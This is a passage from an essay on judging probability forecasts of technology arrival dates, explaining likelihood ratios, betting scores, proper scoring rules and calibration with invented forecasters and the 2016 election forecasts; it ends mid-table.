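Another reply to the sceptic is to compare two forecasts by which one the outcome favours, rather than try to refute each one separately. The philosopher Ian Hacking stated this idea in 1965 as the law of likelihood, which Mayo's *Error Probing Tools versus Logics of Evidence* (2019) sets out. Under this law, data are better evidence for one hypothesis than for another if they are more probable under the first. The statisticians A. W. F. Edwards and Richard Royall later built accounts of evidence on it.

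The measure they use is the **likelihood ratio**, which is the probability one forecast gave to what happened divided by the probability a rival gave it. For the three invented forecasters, the ratios are:

| Milestone arrives in | Narrow ÷ wide | Narrow ÷ late | Wide ÷ late |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2025–27 | 3 | 12 | 4 |
| 2028–30 | 1.25 | 2.5 | 2 |
| 2031–35 | 0.5 | 0.67 | 1.33 |
| 2036–50 | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.5 |
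| Later or never | 0.05 | 0.03 | 0.67 |

A ratio above 1 favours the forecaster named first. If the milestone arrives in 2026, the evidence favours the narrow forecaster over the wide one by 3 to 1, although 2026 was possible but not certain under both forecasts.

Comparing forecasts also solves the problem that any exact date is improbable. The narrow forecaster gave 9 June 2026 about 1 chance in 1,800 and the wide forecaster gave it about 1 in 5,500, so the ratio between them is still 3.

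The rival forecast, like the event, has to be specified in advance. In Royall's example, someone shuffles an ordinary-looking deck and turns over the ace of diamonds. The hypothesis that the deck consists of 52 aces of diamonds gave this result a probability of 1, compared with 1 in 52 for a normal deck, so the likelihood ratio favours the trick deck by 52 to 1. Any other card would favour a deck made up entirely of that card by the same ratio. In a passage quoted in Mayo's *Why the Law of Likelihood is bankrupt* (2014), Royall accepts that the card is strong evidence for the trick deck over the normal one, but says we had such good reason to doubt the trick deck beforehand that we still shouldn't believe in it. A simpler safeguard for forecasts is to ignore anyone who waits until a milestone has arrived to say they expected it on that exact day.

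The philosopher Deborah Mayo makes a more general objection in *BREAKING THE (Royall) LAW! (of likelihood) (C)* (2014). Royall held that observations can be evidence for one hypothesis over another, but not for or against a single hypothesis on its own. Mayo replies that learning that one hypothesis is less likely than another gives her no evidence for or against either. This fairly describes the method's limits. If the milestone arrives in 2033, the late forecaster beats the narrow one by 1.5 to 1, but that doesn't make the late forecast good, because it gave the right range only 15% and the wide forecaster did better than both.

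It is also unclear how large a ratio has to be. Royall suggested treating a ratio above 8 as fairly strong evidence and one above 32 as strong. These benchmarks are useful as rough guides, but a ratio just above 8 is hardly different from one just below it. According to Vieland's *Measurement of Statistical Evidence* (2016), Hacking himself came to doubt that a given ratio means the same thing in every application, though Vieland thinks the problem can be solved.

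### Betting at the forecaster's own odds

The statistician Glenn Shafer expresses the same comparison in money, building on work by the mathematician Jean Ville in the 1930s. Shafer's *The Language of Betting as a Strategy for Statistical and Scientific Communication* (2019) treats a forecaster's probabilities as prices at which the forecaster offers to sell bets. Someone who gives an event a 20% chance will sell, for 20 cents, a ticket that pays a dollar if it happens. A doubter spends a fixed sum on tickets before the outcome is known, and the factor by which the money grows measures the evidence against the forecaster. Shafer suggests that a factor of 5 might deserve attention, and that 100 or 1,000 might be conclusive.

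This betting score is a likelihood ratio. Suppose the narrow forecaster bets a dollar against the wide one, dividing it in proportion to their own probabilities: 60 cents on 2025–27, 25 cents on 2028–30, and so on. Each ticket costs 20 cents and pays a dollar if the milestone arrives in its range. If the milestone arrives in 2026, the 60 cents has bought three winning tickets, and the forecaster ends up with three dollars. If it arrives in 2040, the forecaster has only 4 cents on that range and ends up with 20 cents. These results correspond to the ratios of 3 and 0.2 in the table.

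Putting this in terms of betting helps because people know that bets are sometimes won by luck, so they are less likely to mistake a win for proof. Bets also combine easily across unrelated questions, which is useful because technology forecasters rarely answer the same question twice. Shafer imagines a weather forecaster who decides on a whim each day whether to forecast rain or temperature. A doubter starts with one dollar and bets every day, never risking more than they have accumulated. If they have $1,000 after a year or two, they have made a convincing case against the forecaster, even though the questions kept changing.

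The doubter can also work out beforehand how much they might win. Shafer calls this the implied target, which is the factor by which the bettor's money would typically grow, averaged on a logarithmic scale, if the bettor's own probabilities are right. It is about 1.7 for the narrow forecaster's bet against the wide one, so the arrival of one milestone is unlikely to discredit the wide forecast, even if the narrow forecaster's probabilities are right.

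A doubter who bets against a forecaster and loses money has not shown that the forecaster is good, since the doubter may have chosen a poor bet. Greenland (2021), in *There are natural scores*, objects that there are countless possible betting scores and asks for real examples where the purpose of the study justifies the choice. For forecasts, a rival's published probabilities provide an obvious bet.

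The method can test a forecaster's probability even if that probability is only a personal opinion, because a doubter can still bet against it. Dawid (2004), in *Probability, Causality and the Empirical World*, similarly treats probabilities as personal and gives a way to falsify them.

### The 2016 presidential election

On the morning of the 2016 American presidential election, four well-known forecasts gave Hillary Clinton chances ranging from 72% to 99%, but Donald Trump won. Crane and Martin (2017), in *Rethinking probabilistic prediction in the wake of the 2016 U.S. presidential election*, describe the argument that followed. Some people blamed the polls, while the statistician Rafael Irizarry declared that Nate Silver, who ran the forecasting site FiveThirtyEight, had "once again, got it right". Crane and Martin raise the sceptic's argument again when they ask whether a forecaster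 can ever be wrong if he was right in 2008 and 2012, when his favourite won, and right again in 2016, when his favourite lost.

If we give Trump whatever probability Clinton did not have, the figures are:

| Forecaster | Clinton | Trump | Return on $1 bet on Trump | FiveThirtyEight's likelihood ratio over this forecaster | The same ratio if Clinton had won |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FiveThirtyEight | 72% | 28% | $3.57 | | |
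| New York Times | 91% | 9% | $11.11 | 3.1 | 0.79 |
| Huffington Post | 98% | 2% | $50 | 14 | 0.73 |
| Princeton Election Consortium | 99% | 1% | $100 | 28 | 0.73 |

Crane and Martin also give a figure of 85% for the New York Times, which would lower its ratio from 3.1 to 1.9.

Trump's win doesn't contradict any of the four forecasts. On its own, it is almost no evidence against FiveThirtyEight's forecast, since events with a 28% chance happen often. It is stronger evidence against the Huffington Post and Princeton forecasts. It was also a fair test, because people had been asking for months whether Trump would win.

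Comparing the forecasts gives a clearer result. By Royall's benchmarks, the election was fairly strong evidence for FiveThirtyEight over the Huffington Post and Princeton, and weak evidence for it over the New York Times. A bettor who followed FiveThirtyEight's probabilities against Princeton's would have turned $1 into $28. Only someone who put the whole dollar on Trump beforehand would have won the $100 in the table, so a critic who thought of that bet the next day deserves no credit for it.

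The last column shows that if Clinton had won, Princeton would have come out ahead of FiveThirtyEight by less than 1.4 to 1. Princeton stood to gain very little from being more confident, and it lost a great deal when Clinton lost.

Irizarry's claim is reasonable if it means that Silver did better than the other three. It goes too far if it means that the result confirmed the 72% figure, because a forecaster who had given Trump 60% would have assigned more than twice the probability to his win that Silver did.

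Crane and Martin propose a rule for when such a forecast counts as wrong. Following Cournot, they think only small probabilities are clear enough to act on. Under their rule, the forecaster chooses a threshold, say 5%, and reports every candidate whose probability is above it. The prediction is wrong if the winner is not on the list. At 5%, FiveThirtyEight and the New York Times name both candidates and make no error, while the Huffington Post and Princeton name only Clinton and are wrong. If the model behind the probabilities is correct, a forecaster who follows the rule will be wrong no more than 5% of the time.

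Whether a forecast counts as wrong depends on the threshold. At 10%, the New York Times would be wrong as well (though not on the 85% figure), and at 30% so would FiveThirtyEight. The rule also ignores differences between probabilities above the threshold, so at 5% it treats a forecaster who gave Clinton 94% the same as one who gave her 51%. Crane and Martin acknowledge that a forecaster who always says 50–50 satisfies their condition trivially. The rule encourages the caution they want from forecasters, but we can't use it to tell which of two cautious forecasters knew more.

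Crane and Martin would have forecasters allow for the chance that their model is wrong. In one of their examples, 475 of 1,000 people polled support Clinton, 425 support Trump and 100 don't answer. Ignoring the 100 gives Clinton a 57% chance of winning. If all of them secretly favour Trump, his chance is 56%, and if they all favour Clinton, hers is 68%. Crane and Martin would report 56% for Trump and 68% for Clinton, which add up to more than 100%, and conclude that the poll is inconclusive. Silver could have done something similar. Two weeks before the election he put Clinton's chance at about 85%, and noted that other assumptions would have given her anything from 90% to 99.8%.

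### What a failed firm prediction shows

Firm predictions seem to avoid all these difficulties, but only if they have a deadline. "AGI will arrive by 2010" is false if 2010 ends without AGI, and no one has to choose a threshold or find a rival. Popper observed that a claim that something will happen can't be falsified if it sets no deadline, so "AGI will arrive" is no more refutable than the widest distribution.

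But people often make firm predictions without being certain. Suppose someone says that a technology will arrive by the end of 2030 but privately thinks this is 70% likely, while a rival publicly says 40%. If the technology doesn't arrive, the statement is false, but the failure is only 2 to 1 evidence in favour of the rival's judgement, because the speaker privately gave it a 30% chance and the rival gave it 60%. If the speaker had privately been 99% sure, the same failure would favour the rival by 60 to 1. Listeners can't tell these cases apart, because the speaker uses the same words in both.

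In a passage that Shafer translates, the Italian statistician Bruno de Finetti contrasts forecasting with prediction, which he disliked because he thought it turned uncertainty into a false claim of certainty. He thought adding "I believe" or "perhaps" did not help unless the speaker put a probability on it. Taken literally, a firm prediction gives the opposite outcome a probability of zero, which would make a ticket that pays out on that outcome worthless, but few people who make firm predictions would give such tickets away.

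A firm prediction is easier to refute than a probability forecast, but refuting it may reveal less about the forecaster's judgement. Someone who said "by 2030" may have had the same beliefs as someone who said "70% by 2030". If so, they deserve the same marks for judgement, though the first also deserves some blame for overstating those beliefs.

### What a wide forecast risks

Popper argued that the more a statement rules out, the more informative and the less probable it is. A forecast that a technology will arrive "by the end of 2027" is more informative than one that it will arrive "by the end of 2030", because any arrival date that meets the earlier deadline also meets the later one. A forecaster can always improve their chance of being right by setting a later deadline, but this makes the forecast less informative.

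A forecaster who spreads probability more widely makes a similar trade-off, avoiding a very bad result but giving up the better result that a narrow forecast gets when it is right. A rival can beat a forecaster by at most 1 divided by the probability the forecaster gave to what happened, since the best possible rival gave it 100%. On the ranges in the table, the wide forecaster can lose by at most 5 to 1. The narrow forecaster can lose by 100 to 1 if the milestone arrives after 2050 or never, but by less than 1.7 to 1 if it arrives by the end of 2027.

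The wide forecast still has content, because it scores worse than any forecast that gave the right range more than 20%. The narrow forecast beats it if the milestone arrives by the end of 2030, and the late forecast beats it if the milestone has not arrived by the end of 2035. If the milestone arrives between those dates, the wide forecast beats both because it gave those years more probability. The sceptic is right that no arrival date would contradict "20% for each range", but wrong to infer that every date would be equally good for that forecast.

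The sceptic's worry does apply to a wide forecast that has no rivals. If nobody else publishes probabilities for the same milestone, no other forecast can outscore it, even if a better-informed person would have predicted the date. Someone then has to publish a rival forecast before the outcome is known, even if it only extends an existing trend.

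## How scoring rules treat a hedged forecast

A likelihood ratio compares two forecasts of the same event. A scoring rule instead gives each forecast a number of its own, worked out from the probabilities and from what happened, so that a forecaster's results can be averaged over many questions. One of the oldest is the Brier score, which the meteorologist Glenn Brier proposed in 1950. For a yes-or-no question, it is

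(p − x)²

where p is the probability the forecaster gave, and x is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Lower is better, here and for every score below unless noted. A forecaster who says 90% scores 0.01 if the event happens and 0.81 if it doesn't, while one who says 50% scores 0.25 either way.

### Why honesty pays

Suppose a forecaster believes an event has probability q but reports p. They expect to score (1 − p)² with probability q, and p² with probability 1 − q. Their expected score is therefore

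q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p² = (p − q)² + q(1 − q)

The forecaster can't change the second term, which depends only on what they believe. The first term is the square of the misstatement, which is zero only if p equals q, so they do best by reporting their true belief. A rule with this property is a **proper scoring rule**. Machete (2011), in *Contrasting Probabilistic Scoring Rules*, derives the same result for any number of outcomes.

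For a forecaster who believes an event is 60% likely, the figures are:

| Report | Score if it happens | Score if it doesn't | Expected score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 0.16 | 0.36 | 0.24 |
| 50% | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 90% | 0.01 | 0.81 | 0.33 |

If a forecaster believes the probability is 60%, hedging to 50% worsens their expected Brier score by only 0.01, while exaggerating to 90% worsens it by 0.09. The second penalty is nine times as large because the exaggeration is three times as large and the Brier score squares it. Reporting 70% would also worsen the score by 0.01. The rule therefore penalises timid hedging, but a forecaster who shades every probability by a few points will hardly notice the penalty.

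Some scoring rules that look reasonable are not proper. Suppose a forecaster's score is the probability they gave to what happened, with higher scores being better. Someone who believes an event is 60% likely would expect a score of 0.52 from reporting 60% and 0.60 from reporting 100%. In *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation*, Gneiting and Raftery (2005) took 16,015 forecasts of air pressure over the Pacific Northwest, each based on five runs of a weather model, and looked for the change in the spread of the five runs that gave the best average score. The forecasts' typical error was about 1.55 times the typical spread, so the spread needed widening. Under the scoring rule above, however, the best average score came from shrinking the spread to a twentieth of its size.

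### Scoring the three forecasters

For the three invented forecasters, we need rules that can handle several possible dates. The logarithmic score is

−log₂ p

where p is now the probability the forecaster gave to the range in which the milestone arrived. It counts how many times we have to halve 100% to reach that probability, so 50% scores 1 and 25% scores 2. A forecaster who gave the outcome no chance at all gets an infinitely bad score. The difference between two forecasters' logarithmic scores is the logarithm of their likelihood ratio, so adding up scores over several questions is the same as multiplying the ratios together.

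The ranked probability score also takes account of how near a forecast came. It treats the end of each date range as a separate yes-or-no question, "will the milestone have arrived by now?", and adds up the Brier scores:

Σ (Fₖ − Oₖ)²

Here Fₖ is the forecaster's probability that the milestone arrives by the end of range k, and Oₖ is 1 if it had arrived by then and 0 otherwise. The wide forecaster's cumulative probabilities are 20%, 40%, 60% and 80%. If the milestone arrives in 2028–30, the values of Oₖ are 0, 1, 1 and 1, and the score is 0.04 + 0.36 + 0.16 + 0.04 = 0.60. Both rules are proper.

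| Milestone arrives in | Narrow, log | Wide, log | Late, log | Narrow, ranked | Wide, ranked | Late, ranked |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2025–27 | 0.74 | 2.32 | 4.32 | 0.19 | 1.20 | 2.21 |
| 2028–30 | 2.00 | 2.32 | 3.32 | 0.39 | 0.60 | 1.31 |
| 2031–35 | 3.32 | 2.32 | 2.74 | 1.09 | 0.40 | 0.61 |
| 2036–50 | 4.64 | 2.32 | 1.32 | 1.99 | 0.60 | 0.21 |
| Later or never | 6.64 | 2.32 | 1.74 | 2.97 | 1.20 | 0.61 |

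As with the likelihood ratios, the wide forecaster comes first only if the milestone arrives in 2031–35, and otherwise comes second. On the logarithmic score, the wide forecaster trails the winner by at most 1.58, which happens if the milestone arrives in 2025–27. The late forecaster can trail by as much as 3.58, and the narrow one by as much as 4.91.

The wide forecaster knows in advance that their logarithmic score will be 2.32. The narrow forecaster expects to average 1.53, and will if their probabilities are right.

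The ranked score has a continuous form, the continuous ranked probability score or CRPS, which doesn't depend on how we divide up the dates:

∫ (F(t) − O(t))² dt

F(t) is the forecast probability that the milestone arrives by time t, and O(t) changes from 0 to 1 when it arrives. For forecasts of dates, the score is in years. Gneiting and Raftery point out that the score equals the size of the error when a forecaster puts all their probability on one date, so it can be used to compare a firm prediction with a distribution.

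If a forecaster puts 30% on "never" and the milestone arrives, the CRPS is infinite, because their cumulative curve stays at least 30 points too low from then on. The simplest remedy is to stop counting at a fixed date. If we stop at the end of 2050 and spread probability evenly within each range as before, a milestone reached on the last day of 2030 gives the narrow forecaster a score of 2.0 years, the wide one 3.0 and the late one 7.0. The rule is still proper, but it ignores anything the forecasters said about dates after 2050.

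### Scoring an interval

People who forecast magnitudes often give only an 80% interval. The interval score for such a forecast is

(u − l) + (2/α) × (distance by which the outcome missed the interval)

where l and u are the lower and upper ends, and α is the probability left outside. For an 80% interval, α is 0.2, so every unit of a miss costs 10. Suppose two forecasters are asked for a company's revenue in billions of dollars:

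| 80% interval | Outcome is 20 | Outcome is 30 |
|---|---|---|
| 10 to 25 | 15 | 15 + 10 × 5 = 65 |
| 5 to 60 | 55 | 55 |

The wider interval's width penalty is 40 higher, whatever the revenue turns out to be. It scores better overall only if revenue falls more than 4 outside the narrower interval, which means below 6 or above 29.

The multiplier of 10 makes the rule proper. If a forecaster lowers the upper end of the interval by a small amount, this reduces the width penalty by that amount but adds ten times as much to the penalty for a miss if the outcome lies above the interval. The two effects balance when the forecaster thinks there is a 10% chance of a higher outcome, which is where the upper end of an 80% interval belongs.

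Judging intervals by how often they contain the outcome, and then preferring the narrowest, is not a safe substitute for a proper scoring rule. Gneiting and Raftery simulated 100,000 forecasts of a quantity that was much harder to predict at some times than at others. They compared three ways of setting 95% intervals, all of which contained the outcome about 95% of the time. The method with the narrowest intervals, averaging 3.79 wide, kept them narrow partly by shrinking the interval to a single point when uncertainty was greatest. Its average interval score was 10.64, where lower is better. Intervals that reflected the actual uncertainty were slightly wider, averaging 4.00, but had a better score of 9.55.

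The choice of scale matters for quantities that range over several orders of magnitude. Lifland's 80% interval for the time horizon AI would need ran from 1 month to 1,200 years. Measured in years, its width is almost entirely due to the upper end. If the answer were 10 years, a forecaster who gave 1 month to 600 years would get half Lifland's score, although the two forecasts are similar. On a logarithmic scale, the second interval is only about 7% narrower. The rule is proper on either scale, so whoever sets the question should choose one beforehand.

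### When proper rules disagree

A proper rule guarantees that no forecast can beat the true probabilities on average. It doesn't determine which of two imperfect forecasts is better. Suppose a milestone could arrive in any of three periods and arrives in the third:

| Forecast | Period 1 | Period 2 | Period 3 | Log score | Ranked score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10% | 60% | 30% | 1.74 | 0.50 |
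| B | 50% | 15% | 35% | 1.51 | 0.67 |

B gets the better logarithmic score because it put slightly more probability on the third period. A gets the better ranked score because most of its remaining probability was on the second period, while B had half of its probability on the first.

Statisticians disagree about whether a forecast deserves credit for putting probability on outcomes close to the one that happened. Wheatcroft (2019) argues in *Evaluating probabilistic forecasts of football matches* that it doesn't. Constantinou and Fenton recommended the ranked score for football because a home win is closer to a draw than to an away win. If two forecasts both give 60% to a home win and the home side wins, Constantinou and Fenton prefer the one that put more of the remaining 40% on a draw. Wheatcroft replies that one result can't show which forecast was better, because that depends on the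 true probabilities. In his simulations, the logarithmic score needed fewer matches than the ranked or Brier score to identify perfect forecasts.

The logarithmic score has its own weakness when the outcomes are date ranges, because the result can depend on where the ranges begin and end. If we merge the second and third periods in the example, A gave the correct range 90% and B gave it 50%, so A now wins under both rules.

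The logarithmic score and the CRPS also treat misjudged width differently. In *Asymmetric Penalties Underlie Proper Loss Functions in Probabilistic Forecasting* (2025), Buchweitz, Romano and Tibshirani compare two bell-shaped forecasts that are centred correctly, one with double the right variance and one with half. The wider forecast gets the better logarithmic score, and the narrower one gets the better CRPS. Machete had earlier found that the CRPS penalises forecasts equally for being too wide or too narrow, but for a different kind of error.

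Buchweitz and colleagues ranked ten leading forecasters of American Covid-19 deaths under both the logarithmic score and the CRPS. The four with the widest forecasts placed two positions higher on average under the logarithmic score than under the CRPS, and the four with the narrowest placed 1.75 positions lower. In Gneiting and Raftery's weather data, forecasts scored best when stretched by a factor of 2.41 under the logarithmic score and 1.62 under the CRPS.

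The choice of scoring rule for technology dates should depend on what the forecasts are for. A government deciding when to have a policy ready loses little if the milestone arrives a year later than forecast, so it is better served by the ranked probability score or the continuous ranked probability score (CRPS), which give credit for near misses. The logarithmic score is better for judging which forecaster the evidence supports. In either case, evaluators need to choose the rule in advance, since anyone who chooses it after the outcome is known can pick the rule that makes their preferred forecaster win.

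### Forecasts that name only one date

Many forecasters give a single year, and we can't score it until we know what it represents. For example, if asked for a best guess, the late forecaster could truthfully answer "2043" (the median) or "2029" (one of the most likely single years). If the milestone arrives in 2030, the first answer is off by 13 years and the second by one, though both come from the same beliefs.

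*Making and Evaluating Point Forecasts* (Gneiting, 2009) shows that each way of measuring error rewards a different answer. A forecaster scored on squared error does best by giving the mean of their distribution. The best answer is the median if the score uses absolute error, and the mode if it counts only whether the forecast was right.

A mismatch between the scoring rule and the quantity being forecast can put an unskilled forecaster ahead of a skilled one. Gneiting simulated 100,000 daily forecasts of an asset whose value is usually low but sometimes jumps. A "statistician" knew how the values were generated and forecast the true mean each day. An "optimist" always forecast 5, and a "pessimist" always forecast 0.05.

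| Forecaster | Average squared error | Average absolute error | Average error relative to the forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Statistician | 5.07 | 0.97 | 0.97 |
| Optimist | 22.73 | 4.35 | 0.87 |
| Pessimist | 7.61 | 0.96 | 19.24 |

The statistician wins clearly on squared error, which favors forecasting the mean. The pessimist narrowly wins on absolute error because the median was less than half the mean. The optimist wins on the last measure. If the statistician had known that absolute error would decide the contest, they could have given the median and scored 0.86.

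A forecast of an arrival date often has no mean, because any chance that the technology never arrives leaves the mean undefined. The median is easier to handle because we can score it by its error in years, treating every arrival after some cut-off, such as 2050, as if it happened on that date.

The mode is harder to reward. Gneiting did not know whether any rule could do so exactly for continuous quantities. A later paper by Heinrich, cited in *On the Indirect Elicitability of the Mode and Modal Interval* (2018), is titled "The mode functional is not elicitable", meaning that no such rule exists. For whole numbers, such as calendar years, *Is the mode elicitable relative to unimodal distributions?* (2021) reports that the only suitable rule is essentially to mark the answer right or wrong. Under that rule, anyone who publishes a modal year, as Kokotajlo did, may well expect to be marked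 wrong.

Gneiting also describes a rule for predicting how long patients will live. It counts a prediction as right if the true figure is between half and twice the prediction, so "two months" is right if the patient dies after one to four months. Similarly, "ten years away" would be right for any technology that arrived in 5 to 20 years. That may be close to what many people mean by a rough date, but the prediction most likely to count as right is generally not the mean, median or mode of the forecaster's probability distribution.

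### Why people still misreport

Proper scoring rules encourage honesty only in forecasters who want the best expected score, and many want to come first instead. *Incentive-Compatible Forecasting Competitions* (Witkowski, Freeman and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of one forecaster who thinks an event has an 80% chance and another who thinks it has a 90% chance. If both are honest, the first forecaster wins only if the event doesn't happen, which they think is 20% likely. If the first forecaster reports 95% instead, they win if the event happens, which they think is 80% likely.

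The wide forecaster would face the same temptation. In a contest against the other two on the logarithmic score, they would win with an honest report only if the milestone arrived in 2031–35, which they think is 20% likely. If they knew the others' forecasts, they could submit 6%, 6%, 16%, 41% and 31% for the five ranges. They would then narrowly beat both rivals if the milestone fell in any of the last three ranges, which triples their chance of winning to 60%. But the published forecast would imply that the milestone will probably come after 2035, although the forecaster thinks it more likely to come before.

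Competitors do this in practice. Andrew Landgraf won a 2017 contest to predict college basketball games on Kaggle, a site for data-science competitions. He told Kaggle's staff that he had modelled both the games and his competitors' likely entries, then searched for the entry with the best chance of a prize.

Witkowski and colleagues prove that no contest that picks its winner by a fixed rule can always make honest reporting strictly the best strategy. This is because a forecaster can report infinitely many different probabilities, but the contest has only a finite number of possible results. Some different reports must therefore lead to the same results, so the honest report can't always be strictly better than the others.

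Their solution is a lottery in which a better score gives a forecaster a better chance of winning. With two forecasters and one question, each starts with a 50% chance of the prize, and the better scorer gains half the difference between their Brier scores. In the earlier example, an honest report of 80% gives the first forecaster a 48.5% chance if the event happens and a 58.5% chance if it doesn't. The first forecaster therefore expects a 50.5% chance on average, which reporting 95% would lower to 49.4%. But a lottery on one question hardly favours the better forecaster. Holding a lottery on each of many independent questions, and giving the prize to whoever wins most of them, solves this, because the best forecaster's chance of winning approaches certainty as the number of questions grows.

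Sempere and Lawsen (2021), in *Alignment Problems With Current Forecasting Platforms*, argue that tournaments on the forecasting site Metaculus reward people for distorting their probabilities to try to win one of the few cash prizes, and for withholding useful information. They also prove that the scoring rule of another site, Good Judgment Open, was not proper, because in some situations a forecaster with correct beliefs could improve their expected score by entering a much higher probability than they believed.

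Fear for one's reputation usually has the opposite effect. An analyst who wants to look well informed has a reason to shade their forecast towards what the audience expects, because an unusual forecast that fails is more embarrassing than a conventional one that fails. Forecasters can also widen their distributions to avoid conspicuous failures. Suppose readers count a forecast as a failure only if the forecaster gave the actual outcome less than a 10% chance. The narrow forecaster gave 4% to 2036–50 and 1% to anything later. By raising both to 10% and lowering 2025–27 from 60% to 45%, they can ensure that no outcome counts as a failure. This worsens their expected logarithmic score from 1.53 to 1.69, which many people would accept to avoid being mocked.

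Even without an audience, a forecaster may have good reason to widen a forecast. Buchweitz and colleagues consider a forecaster who has estimated a distribution from past data but suspects that the future will be more or less variable. Suppose the forecast is bell-shaped and the true spread is equally likely to be half or double the estimate. The forecaster then gets the best expected logarithmic score by making the forecast about 1.46 times as wide as the estimate. Buchweitz and colleagues call this hedging and treat it as a departure from the forecaster's honest opinion. But I think the wider forecast is more honest if the forecaster seriously doubts the model, because that doubt is part of what they believe.

 

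### What a score can't recover

A forecaster who says 50% on every question gets a Brier score of 0.25, whether they know nothing or have studied each question carefully and found that both outcomes were equally likely. The wide forecaster likewise gets a logarithmic score of 2.32 for giving each range 20%, whether they had no idea or had found that the date depended on something nobody could predict, such as the outcome of a war. Other forecasters' results can provide some evidence of which is true. If people with narrower forecasts keep doing better on similar questions, the uncertainty was not as great as the wide forecaster thought.

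A Brier score alone is ambiguous because its expected value is the sum of two terms. One measures how far the forecast was from the event's true probability, and the other measures how unpredictable the event was. With many forecasts, one can estimate the two terms separately.

For the same reason, a good average may only mean that the questions were easy. A forecaster who knows the exact probability of every event averages 0.09 on events that are 10% likely and 0.24 on events that are 60% likely. Sempere and Lawsen show how people can exploit this when they choose their own questions. Someone with an average of 0.16 should skip any question whose true probability is between 20% and 80%, even if they know that probability exactly, because they can expect answering to worsen their average. Rules that reward quantity create the opposite incentive. One of them, who ranked in the top 50 on Metaculus,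 thought that a newcomer could reach the top 100 within a few months by copying the community's median on every question.

Gneiting and Raftery advise comparing forecasters only on the same set of questions. Where that isn't possible, meteorologists use skill scores, which measure how much a forecaster improved on a simple reference such as the average weather for that date. Skill scores are generally not proper, so a forecaster can gain by hedging, although the gain becomes negligible over many independent forecasts. A new technology also has no obvious equivalent of the average weather. Muehlhauser complained that old technology forecasts lacked such a baseline.

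A score also does not reflect the forecaster's reasons. In one of Wheatcroft's examples, a forecast that is certain of a home win gets a perfect score when the home side wins, even if the true chance was 90% and a rival had given that figure. Or suppose the narrow forecaster gave 60% to 2025–27 because they expected a new kind of chip, but the chip failed and better software achieved the milestone in 2026. They would score 0.74, the same as someone who gave 60% because they had foreseen the software. To tell the two apart, a reader needs the arguments they published with their forecasts.

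## What calibration shows and what it misses

Many people judge forecasters by a simpler test than a score. They check whether events happen as often as the forecaster says they will. **Calibration** is this agreement between stated probabilities and how often the events happen. If a weather forecaster gave a 70% chance of rain on 200 days and it rained on only 80 of them, or 40%, the forecasts were too high. When perfectly calibrated forecasters give a 10% chance of rain, it rains on 10% of those days, and the same holds for every other probability they give.

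Forecasters vary widely in calibration. *Forecast-Hedging and Calibration* (Foster and Hart, 2021) reproduces a FiveThirtyEight chart in which 107,962 forecasts gave an event a 10% chance, and 9% of those events happened. The pundits Tetlock studied did far worse on ten-year forecasts. *Calibration* (Foster and Vohra, 2011) quotes his finding that optimists gave a 65% chance to rosy scenarios that came true 15% of the time, while pessimists gave a 70% chance to bleak ones that came true 12% of the time.

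Calibration matters to people who have to act on a forecast without knowing the forecaster. Foster and Hart describe a large online retailer whose sales forecasts were badly calibrated, so its buyers had learned to order more than the forecast amounts. When the retailer switched to a more accurate and better calibrated model, it lost money until the buyers stopped ordering extra.

### Calibration for dates

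To check a date distribution, we find the height of the cumulative curve on the day the milestone arrived. If the invented milestone arrives at the end of 2030, that is the 85th percentile of the narrow forecaster's distribution, the 40th of the wide forecaster's and the 15th of the late forecaster's. Statisticians call this step the **probability integral transform**:

u = F(y)

F is the forecaster's cumulative curve, y is the arrival date, and u = F(y) is the percentile where that date falls, written as a number between 0 and 1. If the forecaster's distributions are right, each event has a 10% chance of arriving before their 10th percentile, a 10% chance of arriving between their 10th and 20th, and so on. Over many milestones, the values of u should therefore spread evenly from 0 to 1.

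If a forecaster gives probabilities only for whole years or longer ranges, the outcome's percentile is known only to within a range. For example, an arrival in 2028–30 falls somewhere between the wide forecaster's 20th and 40th percentiles. For whole-number outcomes, *Evaluating Forecasts with scoringutils in R* (2022) recommends drawing the percentile at random from the possible range, so that the percentiles are spread evenly when the forecasts are right.

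Suppose a fourth forecaster published date distributions for ten milestones and no others, and all ten have now arrived. They arrived at these percentiles of the forecaster's distributions:

3, 6, 8, 11, 14, 19, 22, 31, 47, 68

Nine of the ten milestones came before the forecaster's median date. If the forecasts were right and the milestones independent, the chance of nine or more early arrivals would be about 1%, so the forecaster's dates are probably too late. Half of the milestones arrived by about the 17th percentile of their forecast distributions, so a reader might reasonably treat the 17th percentile of the forecaster's next distribution as a better estimate of the median.

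Checking only the 80% intervals would have hidden most of this. Seven of the ten milestones fell between the 10th and 90th percentiles, close to the eight we should expect. The other three all came before the 10th percentile, which hints at the problem.

Other faults leave other patterns. *Forecasting* (2020), a survey of the field, describes how to read them from a chart of the percentiles. With ten milestones, they might look like this:

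| Percentile | Well calibrated | Dates too late | Distributions too narrow | Distributions too wide |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0–20 | 2 | 6 | 4 | 0 |
| 20–40 | 2 | 2 | 1 | 3 |
| 40–60 | 2 | 1 | 0 | 4 |
| 60–80 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| 80–100 | 2 | 0 | 4 | 0 |

The second column shows the fourth forecaster's counts. A forecaster whose distributions are too narrow will often be surprised, both by milestones that arrive early and by ones that arrive late, while a forecaster whose distributions are too wide will rarely be surprised. With only ten milestones, chance can also produce any of these patterns, especially if a single breakthrough brought several milestones forward.

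### Murphy's breakdown of the Brier score

A forecaster can be perfectly calibrated and still tell us almost nothing. If it rains on 30% of days, someone who gives a 30% chance of rain every morning is perfectly calibrated but doesn't help us decide when to carry an umbrella. This forecaster lacks **discrimination**, the degree to which a forecaster gives higher probabilities to events that happen than to those that don't.

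In 1973 the meteorologist Allan Murphy showed how to separate the two qualities. He sorted forecasts into groups that had the same stated probability, and proved that the average Brier score equals

calibration error − discrimination + base-rate uncertainty

Σ wₖ(pₖ − fₖ)² − Σ wₖ(fₖ − f)² + f(1 − f)

Here pₖ is the probability stated in group k, fₖ is the share of events in the group that happened, wₖ is the group's share of all forecasts, and f is the base rate, the share of all events that happened. The last term depends only on the events, so it is the same for every forecaster who answers the same questions.

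Suppose five forecasters answer the same 100 yes-or-no questions about technology, and 30 of the events happen. Two forecasters each use a single probability for all 100 questions. The other three sort the questions into the same two groups. In the group of 60 questions, 6 events happen, and in the group of 40, 24 happen.

| Forecaster | Probability for the 60 | Probability for the 40 | Calibration error | Discrimination | Base-rate uncertainty | Brier score |
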